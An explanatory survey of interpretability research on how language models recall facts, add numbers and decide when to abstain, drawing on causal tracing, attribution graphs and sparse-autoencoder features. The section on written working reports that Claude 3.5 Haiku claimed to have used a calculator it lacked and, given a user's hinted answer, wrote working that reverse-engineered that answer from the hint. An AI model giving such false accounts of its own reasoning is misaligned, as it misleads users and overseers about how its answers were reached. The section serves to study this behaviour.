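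The two studies differ slightly on which MLP layers matter most, but together they give a plausible account of recall. However, both analysed only correct completions, a practice Saynova and colleagues criticise, so the account may describe an average over several kinds of answer.

### Sorting the answers first

Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions by type before tracing them. They built separate datasets, called PRISM, for GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, because each model has stored different facts and picked up different biases.

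Predictions are sorted by three criteria. The first is whether the model is completing a fact, which requires an answer of the right type, such as a place name after "was born in". The second is whether the prediction is confident, defined here as the same answer appearing among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. The third is whether the answer could come from a surface cue.

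The researchers used three filters to detect cues. The first flags overlap between the name and the answer, as in "San Salcos, the capital of", which the model completes with "Sal". The second prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common, and flags the original answer if it appears in the top ten. The third replaces the name with "He", "She" or "It" and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. The researchers also used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 to check whether the model could have memorised a fact.

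| Type | Subject | Requirement for the answer | Prompts for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Subject of a Wikipedia article | The next word does not complete a fact | 1,000 |
| Guess | Real, up to 1,000 page views | Right type, in the top three for only one wording | 3,282 |
| Heuristic answer | Invented | In the top three for at least five wordings, with one kind of cue | 8,352 |
| Recall | Real, at least 1,000 page views | Correct, in the top three for at least five wordings, no cue found | 1,322 |

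The sample of recalled answers has 1,322 prompts, but they are rewordings of only 191 facts. For the Llama models, the sample covers about 600 facts.

### What the four types look like inside

Causal tracing results differed by type. Only recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues described, in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name. For guesses and generic text, the decisive states were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. That late peak was much smaller for recall. Heuristic answers had no decisive location, though the end of the name mattered more for them than for generic text. Results from the Llama models supported the same conclusions.

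Attention knockout also showed a difference between the types. Blocking the last token's attention to the name lowered the probability of a recalled answer by about 80%, of a guess by about 40%, and of the next word in generic text by 7%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt affected guesses more, lowering their probability by about 50%. The corresponding drop for recalled answers in early layers was about 15%, well below the 45% in the earlier study.

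The 40% means that a guess still depends considerably on the name. A name can show that the subject is a person or a band, or that it is probably French, without settling a birthplace. The measured difference is therefore one of degree, with recall depending mostly on the name and a guess depending on both the name and the question.

The results for heuristic answers are harder to explain. Blocking attention to the name had almost no effect on them overall. That makes sense when the cue is in the phrasing, and in those cases the block raised the answer's probability. But when the cue was the name itself, the block lowered the probability only slightly, although nothing else in the prompt would suggest Japan for Hirashima Hideyoshi. Saynova and colleagues leave this open. The information may reach the end of the prompt at layers outside the blocked range, or through the words in between.

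They also trained a small neural network to identify the type of answer from causal-tracing results alone. Its input was the indirect effect at every layer for the first and last tokens of the name and the last token of the prompt. With four equally common types, chance would give an accuracy of 0.25. The classifier reached about 0.72 for GPT-2 XL, 0.78 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and 0.74 for the larger one. Of 250 recalled answers from GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 as heuristic answers and only 15 as guesses. Of 250 guesses, it misclassified 15 as recall. Recall and guessing, at least as PRISM defines them, therefore produce quite distinct causal-tracing results, while recall and heuristic answers are easier to confuse.

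### How a mixed sample misleads

Saynova and colleagues then pooled 330 recalled answers, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses, and traced them together. The average again peaked in the middle layers at the name. A researcher who saw only this average might conclude that these layers are decisive for factual predictions in general, although the heuristic answers and guesses, two-thirds of the sample, show no such pattern.

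Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that noise lowers the probability of one recalled answer from 0.80 to 0.20, and that restoring a middle-layer state brings it back to 0.50. For two guesses, noise lowers the probability from 0.06 to 0.04 and the same restoration does nothing. The average indirect effect is 0.10, nearly half of the average drop of 0.21, and all of it comes from one prompt. To limit this, the researchers divided each effect by the size of the drop on its own prompt:

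$$\text{NIE} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{\left|P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)\right|}.$$

In the example, the three prompts now score 0.5, 0 and 0, averaging 0.17. The peak shrinks but doesn't disappear. The same happened with the real mixture.

The earlier results may come from such a mixture. Saynova and colleagues rechecked the 1,209 prompts that Geva and colleagues had used for GPT-2 XL, which come from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. Of the 510 with a possible cue, 335 have it in the phrasing, 155 in a person's name and 20 in both. Some prompts give the answer away, such as one ending "plays the sport of ice", which the model completes with "hockey". For 22 prompts, adding noise to the name made the answer more probable. Eight contain a "not" that reverses the fact, as in a prompt stating that the language of Louis Bonaparte is not that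 of the "French".

This doesn't overturn the earlier account, because prompts selected for recall show the peak at the name more clearly than the mixed sample did, and the model's answers to them depend more on attention to the name.

### How far to trust the labels

The four groups of answers also differ in their subjects. Recalled answers concern relatively well-known subjects and are all correct, guesses concern obscure subjects, and heuristic answers concern people and things that don't exist. A middle-layer peak could therefore be a sign of a familiar name rather than of a particular fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this, since it reports that some hallucinations draw on stored knowledge of the subject much as correct answers do. Separating familiarity from recall would take several questions about the same person, including some the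 model can answer and some it can't.

Page views are also a rough guide to which facts a model can recall, and PRISM uses the same cut-off of 1,000 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters as for one with 13 billion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested models on scholarly references, found that recall rises with the size of the model and the amount of training text on a topic. The larger Llama may therefore recall facts about subjects too obscure for GPT-2 XL. Some apparent guesses may also come from models that have stored the fact but fail to recall it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly.

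The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects in which no filter found a cue, though it can't have stored any facts about those subjects. For instance, it associated the fictitious Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. PRISM leaves these predictions out of the heuristic group, but similar ones could end up in the recall group. The name filter covers only people, so "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" counts as recall when the model answers "Japan", even though the name of this musical genre sounds Japanese.

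The main causal-tracing plots use each group's most probable predictions. The last token of the prompt had larger effects on the least probable ones, so the contrast may partly reflect the model's confidence. The test also covers only English prompts that begin with the subject, on seven kinds of fact, in models from 2019 and 2023. These problems weaken the claim that PRISM isolates recall, but they probably do not explain the whole contrast, which is large and appears in all three models.

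### Two paths to "basketball"

Causal tracing treats a layer as a unit, so it can't show whether recall replaces a guess or builds on one. An attribution graph can help. Ameisen and colleagues made one for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their 18-layer research model completes this prompt with "basketball" at 65% probability.

The graph contains two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for sport to a group labelled "say a sport", which raises the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports. This path would work in much the same way for any athlete. The other starts at Jordan's name and runs through features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features also connect directly to the answer through attention heads.

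To test this, the researchers suppressed each group separately in the original model. Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features strongly affected the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group, as one would expect if the paths run side by side. In a chain like the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin, suppressing the first step also weakens the next.

Made-up scores for four possible next words illustrate how the paths could combine. A modest lead in total score can become a large lead in probability.

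| Next word | General path | Jordan path | Sum | Probability, general path only | Probability, both paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 6 | 41% | 92% |
| football | 3 | −1 | 2 | 41% | 2% |
| tennis | 2 | 0 | 2 | 15% | 2% |
| Chicago | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2% | 5% |

The model would be guessing between basketball and football if it had only the general path. With only the Jordan path, "basketball" would tie with "Chicago" at 48%, because both words are associated with Jordan and that path does not favor sports. Recall would then be a guess plus a contribution from the name that determines which sport the model answers. This would also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin when its input lacked the chat formatting, because the general path does not depend on facts about the person.

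One graph from a small model is weak evidence for this, especially because the method doesn't explain why attention heads fetch information from Jordan's name. But Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, had already found the same pattern by another method and across several kinds of fact. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a research model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head adds to each word's score, and how much of that contribution comes from each token.

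Some attention heads, called *subject heads*, attend to the name and extract facts about the subject, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". *Relation heads* attend to the question and promote many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the name. Replacing the output of the main relation heads with their output for other subjects did not reduce performance on average. *Mixed heads* do both jobs, and the MLP layers at the end of the prompt promote many answers of the right type regardless of the subject. Most of these contributions could not produce the correct answer alone, but the correct answer is one they have in common.

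Chughtai and colleagues also kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions, so they did not compare recall with guessing. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, their work and the Jordan graph give good reason to think that the general path is active during recall.

Causal tracing would largely miss this path. The noise affects only the name, so anything that depends on the question alone is the same in the normal and noised runs, and restoring it changes nothing. The small late peak for recalled answers in PRISM therefore can't show that the machinery for guessing is inactive. The late peak also can't come from the general path alone, because restoring those late states helps a guess recover from noise in the name, so they must carry some information that depends on the name. The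 evidence fits shared machinery, with an extra contribution from the name during recall, better than it fits two separate routes. Nobody has yet checked this directly by removing the name-specific path from a recalled answer and comparing what is left with the model's guess about an unknown person.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the four-way comparison on a recent model. Some newer work still selects prompts by correctness. *PRISM Edit* (2026), for example, applied causal tracing to 500 items that Llama 3 8B answers correctly. The location of the peak may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLP layers do. A classifier trained on traces from GPT-2 XL would probably not work on those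 models.

The idea that correct answers are a mixed group has better support. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested 16 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They asked the same questions in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages, and measured how far the model's internal state just before the answer drifted from its position for the original question. To make the drift comparable, they removed shifts common to all questions, then divided by the typical distance between two facts of the same kind.

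On new versions of questions it had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed correct 83.8% of the time when the question's states were stable and 66.3% when they were unstable. One change of context switched its answer about the municipality of Acolman from Mexico to Pakistan. This resembles PRISM's use of rewording to identify guesses. But Shi and colleagues don't classify the answers, and an unstable state could equally belong to a stored fact that is hard to retrieve.

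The closest recent counterpart to PRISM concerns the names of drugs. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, used the fact that drug names contain standard parts, called affixes, that indicate a class. A chat model can infer that the invented "dimicillin" is an antibiotic from "-cillin" alone. To find out how far a model relies on such cues for a real drug, they replaced the affix, the rest of the name (the stem), or both with nonsense, and recorded the probability $p$ of the right definition. With R for real and N for nonsense, and the stem written first, the share due to the affix and the share that needs the whole name are

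$$\text{affix} = \frac{p_{NR} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}}, \qquad \text{whole name} = \frac{p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}},$$

averaged over ten nonsense variants. On multiple-choice questions about 653 drugs, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the affix for 120 and on the whole name for 115. For 384 it did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. In open-ended questions, where $p$ is the probability that the model treats the drug as real, antazoline had an affix score of 2.27, which means that the ending on a nonsense stem convinced the model more than the real name did. When the model described antazoline, it attributed to it the mechanisms of another drug, naphazoline.

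Mo and colleagues then copied states from prompts with a real affix into prompts with a wholly invented name. The copied states had strong effects at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The older studies associate much the same places with recall, but here a cue was enough to produce the effect. Heuristic answers in PRISM had no such peak. This may be because the tasks differ and many of PRISM's heuristic answers depend on phrasing rather than on the name.

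The two kinds of drug differed in the information at those places. For drugs the model handled by their affix, copying the state for the full real name helped little more than copying the state for the affix on a nonsense stem. For drugs it handled as whole names, the full name helped more. So a peak at the end of a name isn't enough to identify recall. It also matters whether the effect survives when the affix stays the same and the rest of the name changes.

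## The case that models compute arithmetic by combining approximate rules

A model can recall an author's birthplace only if its training text contained it, but it could work out 36+59 from the question instead of storing the answer. Arithmetic is also easier to study than facts about people, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. An experimenter can run a model on all of them and record exactly when a feature is active.

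### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95, back through an attribution graph. They found several parallel paths.

One path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a *lookup feature*, which responds when the model is adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The lookup feature activates features for sums that end in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum much less precisely. A feature for adding something near 57 helps activate one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A third path, of moderate precision, also contributes to the estimate of size.

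Neither kind of information determines the answer by itself. Twenty numbers from 5 to 195 end in 5, and many numbers are near 92. But any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate of size narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, the answer has to be 95. The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of the correct answer.

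The schoolbook method adds the tens to get 8, then carries a 1 from the ones to make 9. The graph contains no carry step, and none is needed because the estimate is based on both full numbers and so already includes what the ones contribute.

### How to read an operand plot

To find out what each feature responds to, Ameisen and colleagues drew *operand plots*, which are square grids with one of the two numbers being added (the operands) on each axis. The shade of each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign for that sum. Pairs with the same total, such as 0+95, 1+94 and 2+93, lie on a diagonal line.

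| Pattern | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One band parallel to an axis | Rough size of one operand | Near 57 |
| Lines parallel to an axis, ten apart | Last digit of one operand | Ends in 9 |
| Points ten apart in both directions | Last digits of both operands | 6 and 9 |
| One patch | Rough sizes of both operands | Near 36 and near 60 |
| One diagonal band | Rough size of the sum | Near 92 |
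| Diagonal lines, ten apart | Last digit of the sum | Ends in 5 |

Operand plots are better evidence than the usual labels for features, which are based on a sample of texts. For two-digit addition, an operand plot shows a feature's response to every possible input, but it doesn't show what else the feature responds to in ordinary writing.

### Why there has to be a lookup step

It may seem odd that the model doesn't go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues prove that a single feature can't do this. Suppose a feature reads only information copied from the two operands. Its input is then a sum of separate contributions,

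$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,$$

where $u$ and $v$ can be any functions and $c$ is a constant. For any two pairs $(x,y)$ and $(z,w)$, it follows that

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = u(x) + v(y) + u(z) + v(w) + 2c = h(x,w) + h(z,y).$$

If the feature is active on both $x+y$ and $z+w$, each term on the left exceeds the feature's threshold $\theta$, so their total exceeds $2\theta$. The two terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed $\theta$, and the feature must also be active on $x+w$ or $z+y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*.

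A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3. The constraint means it would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. The lookup feature doesn't have this problem. It is active on 36+59 and 16+29, and exchanging the second numbers gives 36+29 and 16+59, where the numbers being added still end in 6 and 9. A feature in a later layer can take input from several lookup features, such as those for 6+9, 7+8 and 1+4, and respond to any sum that ends in 5.

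The constraint comes from the network's design rather than from arithmetic. In Llama 3 models, each MLP neuron multiplies two sums of inputs. A single neuron could therefore pick out a total of 5 if one factor were positive only for totals above 4 and the other only for totals below 6. A model of this kind may have less need for lookup steps.

### What happens when experimenters suppress a digit

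Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. With the 6 gone, the model may have added 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8.

By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6+6, which ends in 2, so the answer should be 92. The model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits. Both wrong answers stay in the nineties, which is good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately. It remains unexplained how the last-digit path chooses a digit when one of its inputs is damaged. As in the Dallas experiments, the intervention also used negative values, so the result may be weak evidence about the model's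 normal behaviour.

The other interventions fit the graph better. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the predictions over a range of about five numbers. This suggests the remaining paths estimate the sum to within about five, which is precise enough for the last digit to determine the sum. In a test on a journal citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

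To check whether the graph for one sum was a special case, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct connections among all the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Features for single numbers again fed lookup features, which fed features for sums. Almost no feature represented the full answer before the last few layers.

### The bag of heuristics

Five months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied individual neurons in the original models, so their result can't be an artefact of a transcoder. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

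Using activation patching, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. On "226−68=", for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to a certain remainder after division or to two equal operands. Each rule raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

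These rules narrow down the correct result, and enough of them can determine it, whereas the surface cue behind a heuristic answer may be unrelated to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. We would expect some accuracy to remain if several rules support each answer. In a stricter test, they used a sum's numbers to predict which neurons should matter for it. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons associated with other rules.

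However, the matching is fairly loose. A neuron counts as following a rule if the sums that activate it most overlap by more than 60% with the sums the rule covers. The experimenters also chose the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may see their own concepts in the patterns.

The model's errors give some support to the account. When it got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons together gave the correct answer too little support, because some were inactive when their rule applied or had too weak an effect. Incorrectly answered sums had slightly more relevant neurons than correctly answered ones, so a lack of applicable rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. In Pythia, the same kind of mechanism already produced most correct answers at the earliest stage of training where the model did arithmetic well, so it doesn't seem to have replaced an earlier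 method.

### Numbers as positions on a clock

Other researchers started from the way models represent numbers. Last digits repeat every ten numbers and evenness every two, so a model could record a number as a set of positions on circular dials, with a full turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that such a code fits the internal states of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They write the state for a number $a$ as

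$$h_a = C\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \ldots,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

with $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$, and a matrix $C$ that they fit to the model. The first term grows steadily while the others go round in circles, so the numbers form a kind of helix.

To test whether the model uses this code, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state the formula gives for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the complete original state. A polynomial fit of the same size raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success.

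Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning one set of dials by the amount shown on the other, a procedure known as the *Clock algorithm*. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into scores for possible answers. The crucial step would need a trigonometric identity such as

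$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

but they could not find where or how the model carries this out. The case for the helix as a representation is therefore stronger than the case for the Clock algorithm as the method of adding.

A simplified calculation shows how the dials can identify an answer. Give each candidate $n$ the score

$$S(n) = \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(n-95)}{T}.$$

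The correct sum, 95, scores 4, the maximum. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only about 1.1, because they differ from 95 on the fast dials. But 85 and 105 score about 3.8, because they match 95 on every dial except the slowest. A little noise in that dial would therefore produce an answer that is off by ten.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found errors of this kind. They trained GPT-2 XL further on addition until it was 99.7% accurate, then filtered the slow or fast waves out of its layers' outputs. Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. These results separate an answer's size from its last digit, much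 as the interventions on Haiku do.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of models they had not trained on addition. 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, as were all of GPT-4's. This fits the periodic account, but it also fits the schoolbook method, where forgetting to carry makes an answer wrong by ten.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

All these studies find that a model determines the size and the last digit of a sum separately and combines them near the end of its computation. The heuristic and periodic accounts can both be true, because a neuron could follow a rule such as "the sum ends in 5" by combining several periodic signals and activating only when they align. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J by modelling the inputs to its most important neurons as combinations of waves. The modelled inputs preserved about 75% of the performance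 achieved with the real ones.

The periodic account seems incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and waves describe these features badly. The helix also did worse than a general-purpose fit of the same size on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one of many components.

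Researchers also disagree about which layers compute the last digit. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the central calculation to MLP layers. Attention may partly be passing on finished results. In GPT-J, some late attention heads read the sum from the end of the prompt, where MLP layers have already assembled it, and write it to the output. The work on Haiku can't settle this because its graphs hold attention fixed.

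Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings on Haiku broadly agree with the bag of heuristics account. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) instead lists their work under "more structured, algorithmic mechanisms", which it contrasts with that account. It adds that there is still no unified understanding of arithmetic in language models.

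### Arithmetic circuits in 2026

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models on arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a core of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Removing this core badly damaged arithmetic, while removing random neurons hardly did. This suggests that the models had not merely memorised strings such as "36+59=95", because rewriting a memorised sum as a story should make a model use different neurons.

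They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The evidence for shared neurons is convincing, but the repair may be less informative than it looks, because the copied values come from the layers where the answer forms and may already contain the right answer.

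Longer sums give a different view of carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, writing the result one digit at a time from the left. Each digit depends on a carry from columns that the model has not written yet. They define a *carry potential* for each position,

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the total of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The correct carry is $\Phi_p$ rounded down. For 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The potential at the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

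In the model's last layer, states with the same column total were ordered by this potential, with no sharp break between one carry and the next. Errors were concentrated between the groups for different carries, as one would expect if the model's estimate of the potential were noisy and sometimes fell on the wrong side of a whole number. Wen and colleagues also corrected many errors by reading the column total and the potential from the model's state and checking them against the digit it was about to write.

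So a model can use an approximate quantity in place of an exact carry. Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not apply to models that split numbers into single digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication explicitly represents an exact carry when a space before each digit of the answer gives it a position to do so. Large models may lack such a step because training on ordinary text did not require it.

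### Is this computing, recalling or guessing?

Haiku's answer to 36+59 counts as computation because "ends in 5" and "near 92" are intermediate results, and interfering with either changes the answer in roughly the expected way. Haiku's addition features also work as part of a longer calculation. When it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for 4+5 push it towards outputting 9 but also feed the multiplication that follows.

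The model still recalls stored facts, such as that 6+9 ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the addition table that many people memorise. There are only 100 such facts for pairs of single digits, and a model that has memorised them doesn't need to memorise all of the 10,000 sums it has to answer. It may still have stored some very common sums whole, which a graph of 36+59 can't rule out.

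Although the parts of the computation are approximate, together they leave only one candidate, so it would be misleading to call the answer a guess. But if the estimate of size is too vague, the model may compute that the sum ends in 5 without determining whether it is 85 or 95, in which case the answer is partly computed and partly guessed.

### When the written working is not the method

Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 does not match the graph. The model might have used a different method in conversation than on the bare prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues also traced its chat answer and found the same kinds of features, including the lookup features. The mismatch is understandable, because Haiku learned to explain sums from people's explanations in its training text but developed its method of adding during training without having to describe it.

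In that example, the explanation came after the answer, but the working that chat models write before they answer can be just as misleading. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Haiku had to find a value and then multiply it by 5.

In the first case, the value was the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows the model computing the square root of 64 and using the result, as in its written steps. Suggesting a wrong final answer in the prompt didn't change this. The model's responses sometimes included second-guessing, but it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer.

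The second value was cos(23423), which the model can't work out directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing, though they can't rule out a calculation that their method fails to detect. Even without calculating, the model could favour some digits over others, since the cosine of an arbitrary large number is more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

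The third case used the same cosine, but the prompt said the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it took the 4 from the hint and divided it by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the experimenters suggested other final answers, its working led to those instead.

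Haiku got 0.8 by correctly calculating 4÷5. A reader who checked only the number might think that it had roughly calculated the cosine, because the true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. The graph doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on what its attention heads attended to.

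## The case that familiar names switch off a default refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a number for cos(23423), although it probably had no way to calculate it. But it declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. To abstain on the right questions, a chat model needs an internal signal of whether it has the answer. Two teams have found features that could provide this signal. In November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues reported features in Gemma 2 that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. Four months later, Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in Haiku in which features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline.

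### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested what the model could say about each.

| Type | Names | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, length, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
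| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

A typical prompt is "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counts as *known* if the model gets at least two of its facts right, and as *unknown* if it gets them all wrong. The researchers discarded names with exactly one right answer, so one lucky guess isn't enough to make a name known, but two are, and genres and countries are fairly easy to guess. The model may also have facts about a player that the three questions miss. Ferrando and colleagues accept both kinds of error because they needed two clearly different groups rather than a perfect classification.

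They then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. For every feature they calculated two *separation scores*:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}},$$

where $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known names on which the feature is active and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names. A feature that is active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones has an unknown score of 0.6. A perfect detector would score 1, and a feature that is equally common in both groups scores 0.

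A feature could score well on players but be useless for songs, so Ferrando and colleagues compared features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they selected a known-entity feature in layer 13 and an unknown-entity feature in layer 15.

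Separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The features that work for all four types are also concentrated in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds up from specialised representations of names to more general ones. Research on factual recall also suggests a simpler reason. Until the early layers have assembled stored facts about a film at the last token of its title, that position probably holds little information about whether the model knows the film.

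### Checking the labels

A small change to a name can switch which feature is active. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features therefore apply across different kinds of names, including those of people, films and songs.

Still, some features picked as the best of many thousands will look good partly by luck. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested theirs on 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not know. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The difference was in the same direction in the two larger models they tested.

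This supports the labels, but the unknown-entity feature failed to activate on nearly half of the songs, and at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature. Some titles may also occur in the training text, for example because an older song has the same name. An inactive unknown-entity feature is therefore poor evidence that the model knows a song.

On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the activity of the features and the probability the model had given to the token. This is evidence against the explanation that the features only measure how predictable a token is, which is plausible because the pieces of a famous name are easier to predict from one another than those of an obscure name. Tokens that activate the unknown-entity feature do tend to be less predictable than others, but the feature is active on only about 0.5% of tokens, so it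 is inactive on most surprising words.

### Steering the model towards and away from abstention

The next experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 and turned the prompts into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" The researchers asked the model 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it replied with a standard phrase saying it lacked information. They steered the model at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

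Without steering, the model abstained on some questions of all four types. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised abstention to almost 100% for each. Adding the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly.

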